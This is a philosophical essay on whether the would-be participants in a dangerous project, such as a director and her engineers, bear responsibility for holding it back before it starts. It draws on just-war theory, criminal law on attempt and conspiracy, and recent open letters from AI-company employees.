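# Moral responsibility of would-be participants in a risky project that has not yet begun

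## What it means to be responsible for something that has not happened

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading artificial intelligence companies asked the United States government to help develop ways to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. One critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

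The idea behind that reply is much older than AI. Some dangerous projects are easiest to stop before they start, and the people best placed to stop them are often the would-be participants, those who would help carry out the project if it went ahead. They might be chemists whom a government wants for a new weapon, or clerks whom a ministry tells to draw up a list of names. Most philosophical writing on responsibility for harm starts from the harm and works back to the people who caused it. This makes it hard to say whether would-be participants are responsible for holding a project back when no one has been harmed yet and perhaps no one ever will be.

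### Looking forward and looking back

Two senses of "responsible" matter here. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to praise, blame or claims for compensation for what has already happened, while forward-looking responsibility means being the one who ought to ensure that something happens or is prevented. *The future of AI in our hands?* (Persson and Hedlund, 2021) points out that other writers call these "retrospective" and "prospective", or "ex post" and "ex ante". The legal essay *Who Is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* describes a person's prospective responsibilities as those she has "before the event", the matters that are up to her to attend to.

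The ship's captain in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* shows how forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility connect. The captain has a forward-looking responsibility for the ship's safety from the moment he takes command. If he sails without reading the storm warning and the ship goes down, people will hold him responsible for the wreck in the backward-looking sense, usually because he might have averted it had he taken his duty more seriously.

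A person can neglect a duty without having any harm to answer for. If a captain ignores a storm warning and the storm passes to the south, he has neglected his duty just as badly as if his ship had been wrecked. A claim for compensation, in turn, does not always depend on a failure of duty. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Many people would say that he should pay something towards it, though he is not to blame.

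Before a project starts, no one can have backward-looking responsibility for its results. *The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017) lists five conditions that engineering ethicists typically set for this kind of responsibility: freedom of action, wrongdoing, foreseeability, capacity and causality. The causality condition cannot be met when there is no outcome yet. Forward-looking responsibility requires only that the agent can do something in the world and take charge of making things happen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), which discusses it for groups. A person can meet that condition before the project begins.

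The same article distinguishes forward-looking responsibility from ordinary obligation. An obligation requires a particular act, whereas a forward-looking responsibility is for bringing about a state of affairs, and the person must judge how to do it. This suits would-be participants, since preventing a disaster may take a resignation in one office and a private conversation with the manager in another. The state of affairs can also be quite general. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* discusses a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. Beforehand, the police had broad duties to protect bystanders, relatives and officers and to keep order. Only afterwards could anyone ask who was responsible for the barrister's death. Similarly, someone can have a duty to prevent deaths without knowing who would die.

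The basis for such a responsibility is harder to identify. When harm has already occurred, some philosophers, including David Lyons and Iris Young according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, derive the duty to repair it from having caused it. This reasoning does not apply when nobody has caused anything. The political philosopher Robert Goodin suggests a more promising starting point, which is to look for whoever is in a position to do something about the problem. But responsibility cannot depend on ability alone. A night cleaner with a key to the laboratory might be able to wreck a project as surely as its director could cancel it, and few people would say that the two are equally responsible for preventing it.

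Persson and Hedlund argue that it makes little moral sense to tell someone that a matter is her responsibility and that she has no say in it. A junior employee may have no vote on whether the project goes ahead, which limits what anyone can expect of her, but she normally has a say over her own labour and can bear responsibility for how she uses it.

### A director and four engineers

In a hypothetical case, a director and four engineers are preparing a project that cannot run without the director and at least two of the engineers. If it runs, there is a 10% chance that it will kill 1,000 people, and its possible benefits do not justify that risk.

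The project needs the director and at least two of the four engineers. The director can therefore stop it alone, but it takes three engineers to stop it without her. A blocking group is a set of people who can stop the project by all refusing, where every refusal is needed. There are five such groups here: the director by herself, and each of the four possible trios of engineers.

The project has a one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is therefore 100, although no run of the project would kill 100 people. Backward-looking responsibility for deaths can arise only in the one case in ten where people die, however the five behave. *Collective Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a group of drunk drivers all drive home impaired and one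 hits somebody. Feinberg says that this driver alone is guilty of the injury but is not necessarily more at fault than the others. The director and her engineers have to decide before they know whether anyone will die, so what they ought to do can depend only on the risk as they are able to judge it then.

Everyone in this case knows the figure of 10%, which makes it easier than many real ones. Real risks may be uncertain, or even impossible to discover before they materialise. Van de Poel and Sand ask how far anyone can be responsible for such a risk, given the common view that people are not responsible for what they cannot control. One reply is that people who do not know the risks have a responsibility to learn about them. *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies* divides forward-looking responsibility for risks into reducing, assessing, managing and communicating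 about them, and extends it to risks that are still uncertain. On that view, engineers who had no idea of the danger would still be responsible, and would first have to find out about it.

### When a project has begun

A project passes through several stages, and people can hold it back at any of them except the last.

| Stage | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Idea | The director thinks of the project |
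| Deliberation | She and the engineers discuss whether to do it |
| Decision | She commits the group to it |
| Preparation | The engineers design, build and test what they will need |
| Start | The director and at least two engineers run it, and the 10% risk becomes live |
| Harm | In one case out of ten, 1,000 people die |

The fourth row is difficult because preparation comes before the start but is also work on the project. An engineer who has spent a year preparing would think the project had already begun. People can also do much of the preparation without intending the project. In December 2016, American technology workers signed a public promise, reproduced in the Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge*, not to build a database of people based on their religious beliefs. The incoming Trump administration's data collection policies were still proposals. But a company that already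 stored its customers' names, addresses and religion would have finished much of such a database before anyone ordered it.

AI companies present a harder version of the same difficulty. According to the July 2026 letter, which thezvi prints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing and improving further AI systems. A model that helps its makers build the next one is both a finished product and preparation for a later one, so it may be impossible to name the day the more dangerous project began.

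There are at least three ways to date the beginning of a project. It could begin with the first act that makes sense only as part of the project, such as ordering a component that has no other use. It could also begin when stopping becomes expensive, or with the first act that can itself cause the harm. The third definition is the most useful for thinking about restraint, because until that act the people involved can still prevent every death. The director's project has not yet begun in this sense. By this definition, if the preparation is itself dangerous, as when researchers must grow a pathogen in order to study it, the risky project starts with the preparation.

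Even if we draw the line there, preparation can still do harm. Each month, the group spends money that its director will not want to waste and produces designs that others could use if it gave up. By the time the engineers are ready to run the project, they may find it much harder to refuse than at the first meeting.

Research on responsibility in technology has often started rather late in a project. In 2015, Robaey and colleagues held a workshop on a product that did not yet exist, a bacterial sensor inside meat packaging that would show when the meat had gone off. They divided its life into six phases: research and development, market approval, use in industry, retail, use by the consumer and waste disposal. Eleven people from industry, government and science then discussed which safety issues belonged to which phase. One finding was that researchers and developers cannot deal with every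 safety issue in their own phase, which is a useful warning against making them responsible for everything. With so few participants, and none from civil society, the result is suggestive at most. Even in the first phase, people are already making the product, and no phase is set aside for asking whether to make it. *AI Mismatches* (2025) relays a similar criticism of work on AI ethics, that researchers assume flawed systems need fixing and never ask what developers should choose not to build.

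### Who is involved

A planner conceives, decides on or organises the project. The director is a planner, and also a would-be participant because the project cannot run without her. The engineers are only would-be participants, though any engineer who persuaded her to take on the project would be a planner too. A supplier provides money, materials or services without joining, like the firm that sells the engineers a pump. A beneficiary stands to gain if the project succeeds. A bystander has no part in the project and nothing to gain from it, but knows about it or could easily find out. One person can have several of these roles. An investor, for example, is both a supplier of money and a beneficiary.

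People at risk from a project are often bystanders to it, and being exposed to a danger is different from being responsible for preventing it. The 272 specialists who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew this distinction. For nearly all of 24 risks, their median rating put the developers of general-purpose AI models between "highly" and "primarily" responsible for addressing them, and they rated governments and other governance bodies similarly high. The people whom AI might harm have little power to do anything about it, and according to the survey's discussion, assigning them the responsibility could make matters worse. One respondent named developers because they decide a model's design. Expert opinion doesn't settle the question by itself, but the same reason applies to the director, who decides the design of her project.

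This argument applies less well to the engineers, who may decide very little, and it doesn't address beneficiaries. Robaey and colleagues describe a separate proposal that the owners of a technology, because they benefit from it, have special forward-looking responsibilities for it, including a responsibility to keep learning about its risks. An investor who has never visited the laboratory might be responsible on that ground.

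There is still a good deal of variation within a single category. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the instigators of a looting mob with reluctant participants who stay at its edge, and gives the instigators more of the responsibility, though philosophers disagree about how to divide it. It also contrasts loose crowds with groups that have leaders and procedures for making decisions. The director's group is organised, which helps anyone who wants to stop the project, because they can take their objections to the director and she can reverse her decision.

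### Ways of holding back

Restraint is any act that holds the project back. The plainest form is refusing to join or, for someone who has already joined, withdrawing. An engineer can also warn the people at risk or the authorities, persuade the director, organise her colleagues, or ask for limits from outside, such as a law or an inspection. The workers behind the 2016 pledge ranked several of these steps: raise the issue with the company's leadership, blow the whistle, protest, and resign as a last resort. In 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI tried persuasion. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use their AI.

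The most drastic response is not always the most effective. If an engineer resigns on the first day, the three others can still run the project, whereas an engineer who stays and persuades the director to cancel it has ended it. But staying means contributing to the preparation in the meantime, and the director may never change her mind. Sinofsky and the employees he criticised disagreed partly over this choice. He replied that they could simply stop, whereas they wanted the government to support work on tools for pacing the whole field later. As The Next Web points out, their letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

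The case of the director and her engineers raises three questions. The first is whether anyone has a responsibility to hold back while the project is only a plan and may never go ahead. If someone does, the second is whether that responsibility falls only on the director, who can end the project by herself, or also on the engineers, none of whom can. The third is how much it requires of them, including whether an engineer has done enough by turning down the job or must also look for two colleagues to refuse with her, and how much she must sacrifice.

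## Whether planning and preparing a harmful project is already wrong

The director is the easiest of the five to judge, since the project was her idea and she can end it alone. In the simplest case, she wants the 1,000 people dead, and her project is a weapon with a one-in-ten chance of working. She has decided to use it and the engineers have started building it, but nothing in the laboratory could hurt anyone yet. If she is already doing wrong, she ought to stop today, but if she isn't, it is hard to see what anyone could blame her for before the launch.

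### The risk that a plan creates

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, argues that people can be responsible for a threat long before they carry it out. His main subject is war, including the status of soldiers who have not yet been ordered to fight, but he also discusses a man who is seriously considering whether to kill someone. The chance that the victim would be murdered was near zero before the man had the idea, and it is 10% while he deliberates. Suppose the only way to remove this risk is to kill him now. Either the victim must live with the risk or the man must be killed. McMahan thinks that justice puts the burden on the man because he wrongfully created the situation. He makes the same argument about a man who has already formed the intention to kill.

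The man might still change his mind, and killing him now would take away that chance. McMahan doubts that an innocent person should have to bear a significantly higher risk of being murdered to preserve it. He also concedes that the question has little practical relevance, because nobody can detect a bare intention and there are usually less harmful ways to prevent a murder.

A high probability of doing harm would not by itself make the man "liable", McMahan's word for someone who has lost the right not to be attacked for a certain purpose. In an earlier paper, *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, he imagines a five-year-old boy with a rare combination of genes that makes him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer. The boy has committed no crime. Locking him away for life might be permissible, as quarantine is, but it would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation.

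McMahan contrasts the boy with an enemy who knows that you will soon be temporarily paralysed. The enemy plans in his diary how to kill you while you are helpless, and he persuades the police that you are imagining it. You would not wrong him by killing him first if you had no other way to survive. McMahan thinks this would be true even if the enemy had formed the intention to kill you but had not planned how. So a man who is 10% likely to kill can be liable when a boy who is 99% likely to kill is not, because only the man is responsible for the risk.

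The director resembles the man. Suppose that while she was deciding, there was a one-in-five chance that she would go ahead. With a weapon that works one time in ten, the 1,000 people faced a 2% chance of dying. Now that she has decided, the chance of a launch is nine in ten, and they face a 9% chance of dying. She could reduce that to roughly zero by cancelling. She would lose a project, which is far less than McMahan's murderer stands to lose, so a much smaller risk is enough to justify asking her to cancel. Evidence is also less of a problem, because she knows what she intends. Outsiders do not have that knowledge, and McMahan remarks that the ethics of prevention would look very different if we had an infallible "intentionometer".

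### Whether anyone is culpable before the last act

The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, writing with Stephen Morse, would say that the director has not yet acted culpably. In *When Are Inchoate Crimes Culpable and Why?* (2009), a chapter about crimes begun but not finished, they consider whether culpability starts when a person forms the intention, takes a substantial step towards carrying it out, comes dangerously close to success, or performs the last act. They choose the last act, which releases a risk that the person believes she can no longer control by reason and will alone. A gunman performs this act when he pulls the trigger, and the director would perform it when she launches the weapon.

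Alexander and Ferzan (2012), in *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, give several reasons. The director may change her mind before the launch. They think all intentions about the future are conditional, and hers is too, since she would presumably drop it if the money ran out or the targets moved away. Nobody knows what the circumstances will be at the launch, and some might make it more or less blameworthy. Intentions also waver and vary in how long they last. A director who makes and drops the decision six times in a year is not obviously better or worse than one who decides once and never thinks about it again.

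Richard Lippke writes in *Attempts and Renunciations* that they also draw on the philosopher Antony Duff. Duff argues that the state should be slow to coerce people on the grounds that they are likely to do wrong, since that treats them as though good reasons could not dissuade them.

This view has some awkward results. Walen (2010), in *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, describes a man who chases someone through a crowd, waving a gun and looking for a clean shot, and then loses him. Because he never fired, Alexander and Ferzan can blame him only for frightening people, as they would a practical joker running around with a realistic toy gun. On the same view, if the police seized the director's finished weapon an hour before the launch, she would have done nothing worse than cause alarm. Lippke objects that people like her may have stopped short of the last act only by luck, and seem to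 deserve the same as those who performed it. Alexander and Ferzan could rightly answer that the director never made the final choice, but she had spent a year making it easier to choose wrongly.

Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, argues that the state may stop a person who has acted on an intention to cause harm, even before the project begins, and that this person cannot complain that he might have changed his mind. An agency could supervise him, with regular reviews, until he showed that he had given up the intention. Ferzan (2011), in *Inchoate Crimes at the Prevention/Punishment Divide*, points out that such prevention can respond to a change of mind in a way that punishment cannot.

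Ferzan and McMahan would both allow someone to stop the director now. They disagree about how much she is already responsible for, but the difference may be small, since Ferzan describes the person the state may stop as having a culpable state of mind.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the director deserves punishment for what she has already done. The possibility that she will change her mind bears differently on what she must do now. It supports a duty to stop, since only someone who is able to stop can have that duty, and Alexander and Ferzan insist that she can stop at any point before the launch. Even if they are right that she doesn't yet deserve punishment, it doesn't follow that she may continue building.

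Some planners can perform their last act long before the project begins. If someone designs a weapon and hands it to a group that can launch it without her, she loses control of the risk that day. By Alexander and Ferzan's own test, she would be culpable from then on, even if the launch is years away.

### Where criminal law draws the line

Criminal liability usually begins somewhere between the first intention and the last act. The Model Penal Code, a model statute published by the American Law Institute in 1962 and borrowed from by many US states, makes a person guilty of attempt once she has taken a "substantial step" towards a crime she means to commit. The step must strongly corroborate her purpose, and lying in wait for a victim or scouting a building can be enough. Lippke describes a man who watches a bank for two weeks, drives there with a gun, a mask and a bag, starts up the steps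 and then turns back. He has already taken several substantial steps, and the villainous director, whose weapon is half built, probably has too.

Conspiracy begins even earlier, when two people agree to carry out a crime. For the most serious crimes, the Code requires no further act by either of them. If the engineers shared the director's purpose, all five would be guilty of conspiracy on the day they agreed.

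McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, explains laws of this kind by the risk that planners create. People can change their minds until they take decisive action, but effective defence often can't wait that long, so the law cannot give wrongdoers every chance to draw back. The Code's official commentary, reproduced in the casebook chapter *Inchoate Offenses*, adds that it would offend most people's sense of justice to let off a would-be murderer who fails only because, by luck, the bullet misses.

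Lippke defends this approach as a "buffer zone" around the harm. The police can charge people who enter the zone, but those who turn back voluntarily can use the defence of renunciation. People therefore keep most of the opportunity to change their minds that Alexander and Ferzan want to protect. What a person must do to withdraw depends on what she has already done.

| What the person has done | What she must do to escape liability under the Code |
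|---|---|
| Attempted a crime, without yet completing it | Abandon the effort, or otherwise prevent the crime |
| Asked someone else to commit a crime | Persuade that person not to, or otherwise prevent the crime |
| Conspired with others | Thwart the conspiracy |
| Helped or encouraged someone who is going to commit a crime | End her involvement beforehand, and either cancel the whole effect of her help, warn the police in time or make another proper effort to prevent the crime |

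For attempt, solicitation (asking someone else to commit the crime) and conspiracy, the change of purpose must also be "complete and voluntary". Waiting for a better moment or stopping because a police car has appeared doesn't count. Leaving a conspiracy is not a defence. When a member tells the others that she is leaving, the time limit for prosecuting her starts to run, but she is still guilty of having conspired.

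The meaning of "voluntary" is open to dispute. Lippke imagines a sniper who has his business rival in his sights and then lowers the rifle. Lippke would accept the defence whether the sniper stopped out of conscience, at the thought of his children or for fear of prison, because in each case the sniper reasoned his own way out of the crime. Lippke would accept it even if the sniper only controlled himself that morning and kept the rifle. But Lippke would reject it if the sniper stopped because a neighbour came out onto the porch, since the sniper would otherwise have fired.

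Motive matters less to a moral duty to prevent harm. If the director cancels because she fears prison, the 1,000 people are as safe as if she had repented, so long as she doesn't start again. The rule against postponement also applies to this duty, because a director who puts the weapon aside until the inspectors have gone has reduced the risk only temporarily.

There is also a good moral reason to ask more of people who have involved others. Someone who attempts a crime alone removes the risk by stopping, but someone who has recruited accomplices leaves part of it in place, because they can carry on without her. If planning is wrong because it raises the risk to other people, a planner ought to remove the risk she has added, and stopping is enough only if it does that. Stopping is enough for the director at present, since the project cannot run without her. If she had trained a deputy to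 replace her or sent the designs to another group, she would have to do more, perhaps talk the deputy out of it or warn the people at risk.

The requirement to thwart a conspiracy seems too strict as a moral rule, though. Suppose a planner resigns, pleads with the others and goes to the police, who don't believe her. If the weapon is launched anyway, she has no defence to conspiracy under the Code, even though she did all she could. The rule for helpers is a better guide because it accepts a timely warning or another proper effort, and nobody can be obliged to succeed when success depends on other people. She may still be responsible for starting the project.

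Even a planner who stops in time can still have done wrong. Lippke allows that someone with a good renunciation defence might still be guilty of creating an unreasonable risk. If the director cancels after six months, she does what she ought to do from then on, but she has already exposed 1,000 people to danger for six months without good reason.

### When nobody wants the harm

Few people who plan dangerous projects intend to harm anyone. In the original case, the director wants to achieve the project's goal. She foresees the unjustified risk of deaths but does not intend them.

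Most criminal law on preparation no longer applies to her. Under the draft rule in the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report 7*, a person attempts a crime such as murder only if she desires the death or believes it practically certain, and a 10% chance is far below practical certainty. Conspiracy under the Model Penal Code likewise requires a purpose of promoting the crime. The director might be guilty of endangering people once she runs the project, and of a more serious crime if they die. But while she prepares, she is probably committing no crime unless some other law forbids the project itself.

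The director is still doing something wrong. Her project has a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, and the villain's weapon has a one-in-ten chance of working. Any of the 1,000 who heard about both would have as much reason to want the project stopped as the weapon. The villain is surely the worse person. She is also more dangerous in the long run, because she would try again after a failure, whereas the director would be glad of a safer design. But neither difference gives the director permission to impose the risk.

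McMahan's argument from raised risk therefore still applies, with one change. In the case of the murderer, McMahan relies on an increased chance that someone will be wrongly killed and on a blameworthy intention. The director's case also involves that increased chance, but instead of intending to kill, she is willing to impose a risk she knows is unjustified. Ferzan explicitly treats such willingness as sufficient once the person acts on it.

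McMahan goes further and argues that a person can be liable without being at fault. A careful driver sets off for the cinema in a well-maintained car, and a freak event sends it veering towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. McMahan thinks he may kill her, because she chose an activity that she knew carried a small risk of killing someone. He admits that not everyone agrees. But the car is already out of control when the pedestrian acts, and it would be absurd to claim that he would have been entitled to stop her from leaving home. The example gives some support to holding people responsible for unintended dangers once they have arisen, but very little to interfering with their plans. The case against the director doesn't depend on this example, since her risk is neither small nor justified.

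McMahan's claim about deliberation is harder to apply to risky projects. Nobody has a good reason to deliberate about whether to commit a murder, so a man who does so is already to blame for deliberating. But a director considering a risky project has to deliberate, because that is how she finds out whether the risk is worth taking. Even if her deliberation raises the danger to 1,000 people from almost nothing to 2%, she may have done nothing wrong. She does wrong if she presses on after getting good reason to think the risk unjustified, or if she commits herself to the project without looking into the risk.

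For Alexander and Ferzan, it makes little difference that nobody wants the harm. *The Locus of Culpability* (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse 2012) treats all crimes as the culpable creation of risk, so the same test applies to a murderer and a reckless engineer. But two of their reasons become stronger when the harm is unwanted. First, a murder planned for next year will almost always still be wrong next year, whereas a project that carries a 10% risk today may carry a much smaller one when it is ready, perhaps because the engineers have used the time to make it safe, and running it could then be justified. Second, the director may intend to run the project only if tests show that the danger has gone, and that condition matters morally.

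How far that condition excuses her depends on whether she would keep to it. Suppose there is an even chance that the engineers will remove the danger completely, and a 30% chance that the director would run the project anyway if they failed. The chance that 1,000 people will die is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 1.5%, and the expected number of deaths is 15. If she would certainly cancel, both figures are zero. The chance that she would go ahead anyway is likely to grow as the group spends more on the preparation. A director who is serious about her condition can reduce that chance in advance, for example by writing out which test results would make her cancel and giving someone else the power to hold her to them.

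Unlike someone planning a murder, the planner of a risky project may never have asked how dangerous it is. According to Walen, Alexander and Ferzan blame people only for risks they were aware of when they acted, though an earlier choice that led to the inattention can be culpable. Walen thinks this excuses too many people. A mother who leaves her child in the bath to answer the door may not notice the danger, but a reasonable parent would have thought about drowning before the bell rang. On either view, a director who is sincerely unaware of the danger when she starts the project may have done wrong months earlier, when she could still have found out how dangerous it was.

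## Whether those who would only carry out the plan share responsibility for it

The engineers did not come up with the project, and they may not know about it. Suppose they joined the director's laboratory a year before she had the idea, and she has told nobody. They calibrate instruments and order parts. The director has put 1,000 people at risk by planning the project, but it is hard to name anything the engineers have done to create that risk.

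Philosophers have studied the position of people who would only carry out a plan most closely in the case of soldiers. In McMahan's "Unmobilized Military" example, a country's leaders are secretly preparing an unjust war for next year, while their soldiers train on their bases with no reason to suspect anything. The target country has decisive evidence of the plan, but diplomacy would fail. Killing the leaders would also fail, because their successors would take it as proof of aggression and go to war. Only an attack on the soldiers could prevent the war, so McMahan asks whether they have done anything to lose their right not to be attacked.

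In *Duty and Liability* (2012), the legal philosopher Victor Tadros sets out McMahan's conditions for using defensive force to kill someone who is liable. The threat must be wrongful, the person must be responsible for it, and killing must be both necessary and proportionate. In a civilian project, people can refuse to take part, speak out, or go to regulators and the courts. Force against the participants is therefore unnecessary, and the writing on war does not support it. Only the account of responsibility applies to such a project, because it explains how someone might share responsibility for a plan she did not make.

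### McMahan's two conditions

McMahan was doubtful at first. In his 2006 paper on preventive war, he rejected as far too permissive the idea that soldiers might be liable simply because they would obey an unjust order. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s had shown that most people are strongly disposed to harm others unjustly if an apparent authority orders them to. If that disposition were enough, most people would be liable, so a person must have done something to be liable.

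McMahan later defended two conditions. The soldier must have chosen to join the military, even if under some compulsion, and there must be a substantial probability that he would obey an order to fight. Neither condition is enough by itself. In a country with universal conscription, pupils in their last year of school may be certain to fight within a few years, but not because of any choice they have made. A soldier who would refuse the order chose to join but poses no danger.

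Joining matters because the soldier commits in advance to obey. Recruits know the army expects obedience, most swear an oath, and they face severe penalties if they disobey. McMahan knew a US Army colonel who was convinced that the Iraq war was unjust and despised the administration that had started it, but who said he would still fight to the best of his ability if sent there.

Leaders also cannot fight a war by themselves. Their plan endangers the neighbouring country only because soldiers will carry it out, so a soldier who is ready to obey adds to the risk. The director's project shows how large this effect can be. She has decided to go ahead and needs at least two of the four engineers, who decide independently. If each has a 95% chance of saying yes, she is almost certain to find two, and the 1,000 people face nearly the full 10% risk. If each has only a 20% chance, the probability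 that at least two will agree is 1 − 0.8⁴ − 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 18%, and the risk to the 1,000 people falls to about 1.8%. The director's intention is the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the engineers' readiness to go along with her, and it exists before any of them has heard of the plan.

McMahan adds that the soldiers could have foreseen their position, because everyone knows that soldiers often fight in unjust wars and that very few refuse. Enlisting makes a soldier liable only if it is why he is likely to become a threat.

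He concludes that soldiers can share responsibility for a threat they know nothing about, since their wills have become "extensions" of their leaders' wills. The metaphor overstates the leaders' control, because a soldier can still refuse, but the argument about risk doesn't depend on the metaphor.

### Responsible without being to blame

Many soldiers join because the state makes the alternative unpleasant. McMahan argues that duress can remove a person's culpability without removing his responsibility. Someone who harms an innocent person under duress may be blameless and still owe the victim compensation. Only a recruit whom the state enrols against his will, and locks up if he resists, has made no choice. But duress does reduce responsibility. In the 2006 paper, McMahan thought that conscripts who know nothing of the plan bear very little responsibility.

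His main example of responsibility without fault is the Conscientious Driver, a careful driver on her way to the cinema. She did nothing wrong by setting out, but he holds her responsible for the danger to the pedestrian.

Soldiers risk doing something worse than the driver does, since they may kill people intentionally, whereas she could only kill by accident. But she set out freely and for her own enjoyment, while many soldiers joined under pressure. For a project that has not begun, it matters more that a soldier must still choose to fight, while the driver has no choices left because her car is already out of control.

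McMahan treats that future choice as a matter of probability, and an outsider deciding whether to act can hardly do otherwise. But the soldier cannot excuse himself by pointing out that nearly all soldiers obey, because whether he obeys is up to him. The same is true of the engineers, each of whom can make McMahan's second condition false by deciding not to take part.

A harder case is the soldier who joined to defend innocent people and reasonably expected his country to fight only just wars. McMahan generally holds that people do not become liable to defensive attack by acting with moral justification, and this soldier seems to have had a justification for joining. The driver had no such justification, because her trip was permissible but not morally important.

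McMahan answers with a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An act is justified in the evidence-relative sense if the evidence available to the person supports it, and in the fact-relative sense if the facts support it. The soldier's decision to enlist was justified only in the evidence-relative sense, because his leaders were going to plan an unjust war. McMahan thinks this justification protects the soldier from blame, but that only fact-relative justification would protect him from liability. He acknowledges that some philosophers think the evidence should be enough.

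McMahan's account makes liability depend heavily on luck. He imagines two neighbouring countries. One has no recent history of aggression, and its soldiers joined for admirable reasons, but its leaders are now plotting a war. The other has attacked its neighbours several times, and its recruits had good reason to expect further attacks, but its leaders have just given up aggression. The soldiers of the first country are liable and those of the second are not. McMahan replies that luck alone never makes soldiers liable, because those of the first country must also be ready to obey. That is true, but the soldiers of the second country may be just as ready.

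It is hard to accept that a blameless person could lose his life because of this kind of luck, but much less strange that luck should affect what someone has to prevent. A ship's captain who meets a storm has more to do than one who meets calm water, and nobody thinks this is unfair to him. If the director of one laboratory plans a dangerous project and the director of another does not, the engineers in the first have something to refuse, even if the engineers in both took their jobs for equally good reasons.

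### People who contribute very little

Seth Lazar argues in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War* (2010) that McMahan cannot draw a line between soldiers and civilians. Many soldiers do very little. Brigadier-General S.L.A. Marshall claimed that only 15% to 25% of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. Other researchers have criticised his methods, though some support his basic finding. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the crew are cooks, mechanics and others who only help to make attacks possible.

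Civilians make small contributions too. They pay taxes and supply the army, and a maths teacher may have taught a future gunner the skills he needs. If a tiny contribution is enough for liability, many civilians are liable. If it isn't, so many soldiers escape liability that hardly any war could be fought justly. Lazar also doubts that minimal responsibility could ever justify killing someone. In one of his examples, a gunsmith legally sells a gun to a man who uses it to attack his former boss. On McMahan's account, she is responsible for the attack, though blameless, because selling guns is risky.

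A similar problem arises in the director's laboratory. The engineers may contribute most, but the project also needs an accountant and someone to order the parts, and all of them relied on teachers to learn their skills. Lazar's doubt about killing does not apply to a duty to hold back, which is a much smaller burden than a soldier's death. But a theory of responsibility would still be useless if it included the engineers' old physics teachers.

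In *Complicitous Liability in War* (2013), Saba Bazargan tries to explain shared liability by looking at people's roles. In one example, a gang plans to rob a bank and kill the witnesses, but the recruit acting as look-out falls asleep. Her absence would have changed nothing, yet she seems to share liability for the murders. On Bazargan's account, this is because she took on a role whose function was to help bring the murders about. She need not care whether the robbery succeeds, so long as she intends to do her part.

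A role carries more liability the more the person in it is supposed to contribute. A rifleman's role is meant to contribute far more to a war than a taxpayer's, so a rifleman who never fires bears more liability than a taxpayer, even if neither achieves anything.

Other philosophers reject this solution. Lazar (2016), in *Complicity, collectives, and killing in war*, denies that complicity can separate soldiers from civilians in the way that Bazargan wants, and Jensen (2020) argues that merely intending to take part does not make someone liable if the intention has no effect. Their dispute is largely about people like the sleeping look-out, who turned out to contribute nothing. Before a project starts, nobody can know who those people will be, so what a role is meant to contribute is a reasonable guide to what the person in it will contribute. This guide ranks the engineers well above the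 accountant and excludes their teachers altogether.

The look-out, however, knew about the planned killings. Bazargan accepts that in many joint activities an innocent mistake about what the group is doing reduces or removes a person's complicity. Soldiers are an exception, because anyone who goes to war can recognise that the war might be unjust and that killing in it would then be a grave wrong. An engineer who thinks she is designing a water pump has not accepted that kind of risk, though she may have if she joined a weapons laboratory.

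### Duties that nobody chose

McMahan and Bazargan both base responsibility on a voluntary choice. Tadros thinks this leaves out too much, because he holds that liability rests on duty and that a person can acquire a duty without choosing anything. A passer-by who finds a child drowning in a pond must save her even if he has to make some sacrifice to do so, though he had nothing to do with the danger. If he refuses, others may force him to make that sacrifice.

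Tadros applies the same idea to people who contribute to a threat unknowingly. Suppose a man has given money to a charity for 20 years, with no reason to suspect that it is a front for criminals who are plotting to kill innocent people. Tadros believes the man now has a stronger duty to prevent the killing than someone who never gave anything, though he doesn't have to sacrifice his life to do so. If the man had done paid work for the charity, his duty might be stronger still.

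McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, objects that Tadros's argument would cover too many people when applied to states. Almost everyone with a job makes a tiny contribution to some state's ability to fight, and because of global trade, much of the world contributes to the wealth of any major power. He doubts that ordinary work could create a duty to suffer harm in war. If their contributions do give citizens a duty, he thinks the most plausible one is a duty to oppose the unjust war, which they can fulfil by taking reasonable action.

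The disagreement about would-be participants is narrower than it looks. The donor's money went to the organisation that is plotting the murders, which is a much closer connection than a taxpayer has with a war. The engineers' connection is closer still, because the director is counting on their work. Even if they could never have foreseen the project, they plausibly have more reason than a stranger to oppose it once they find out. A duty to oppose something is also much easier to justify than a duty to suffer harm for it.

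McMahan argues that nobody becomes liable simply by belonging to a nation or an ethnic group, because liability is a matter of "choice and action". He points out that an American soldier who walked onto a Swedish base today and killed a soldier there would be a murderer, even though the victim was in uniform. He therefore rejects the inference that if soldiers are responsible because they belong to an army, every employee may be responsible for whatever her employer plans.

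Thomas Hurka (2007), in *Liability and Just Cause*, gives joining much more weight. He argues that people who freely become soldiers give up their right not to be killed by enemy combatants in a war between their states, even if they have no responsibility for their state's wrong. Whether or not this is a good account of armies, it would be a poor account of employment, since an engineer who signs a contract doesn't agree to answer for whatever the director later decides to do.

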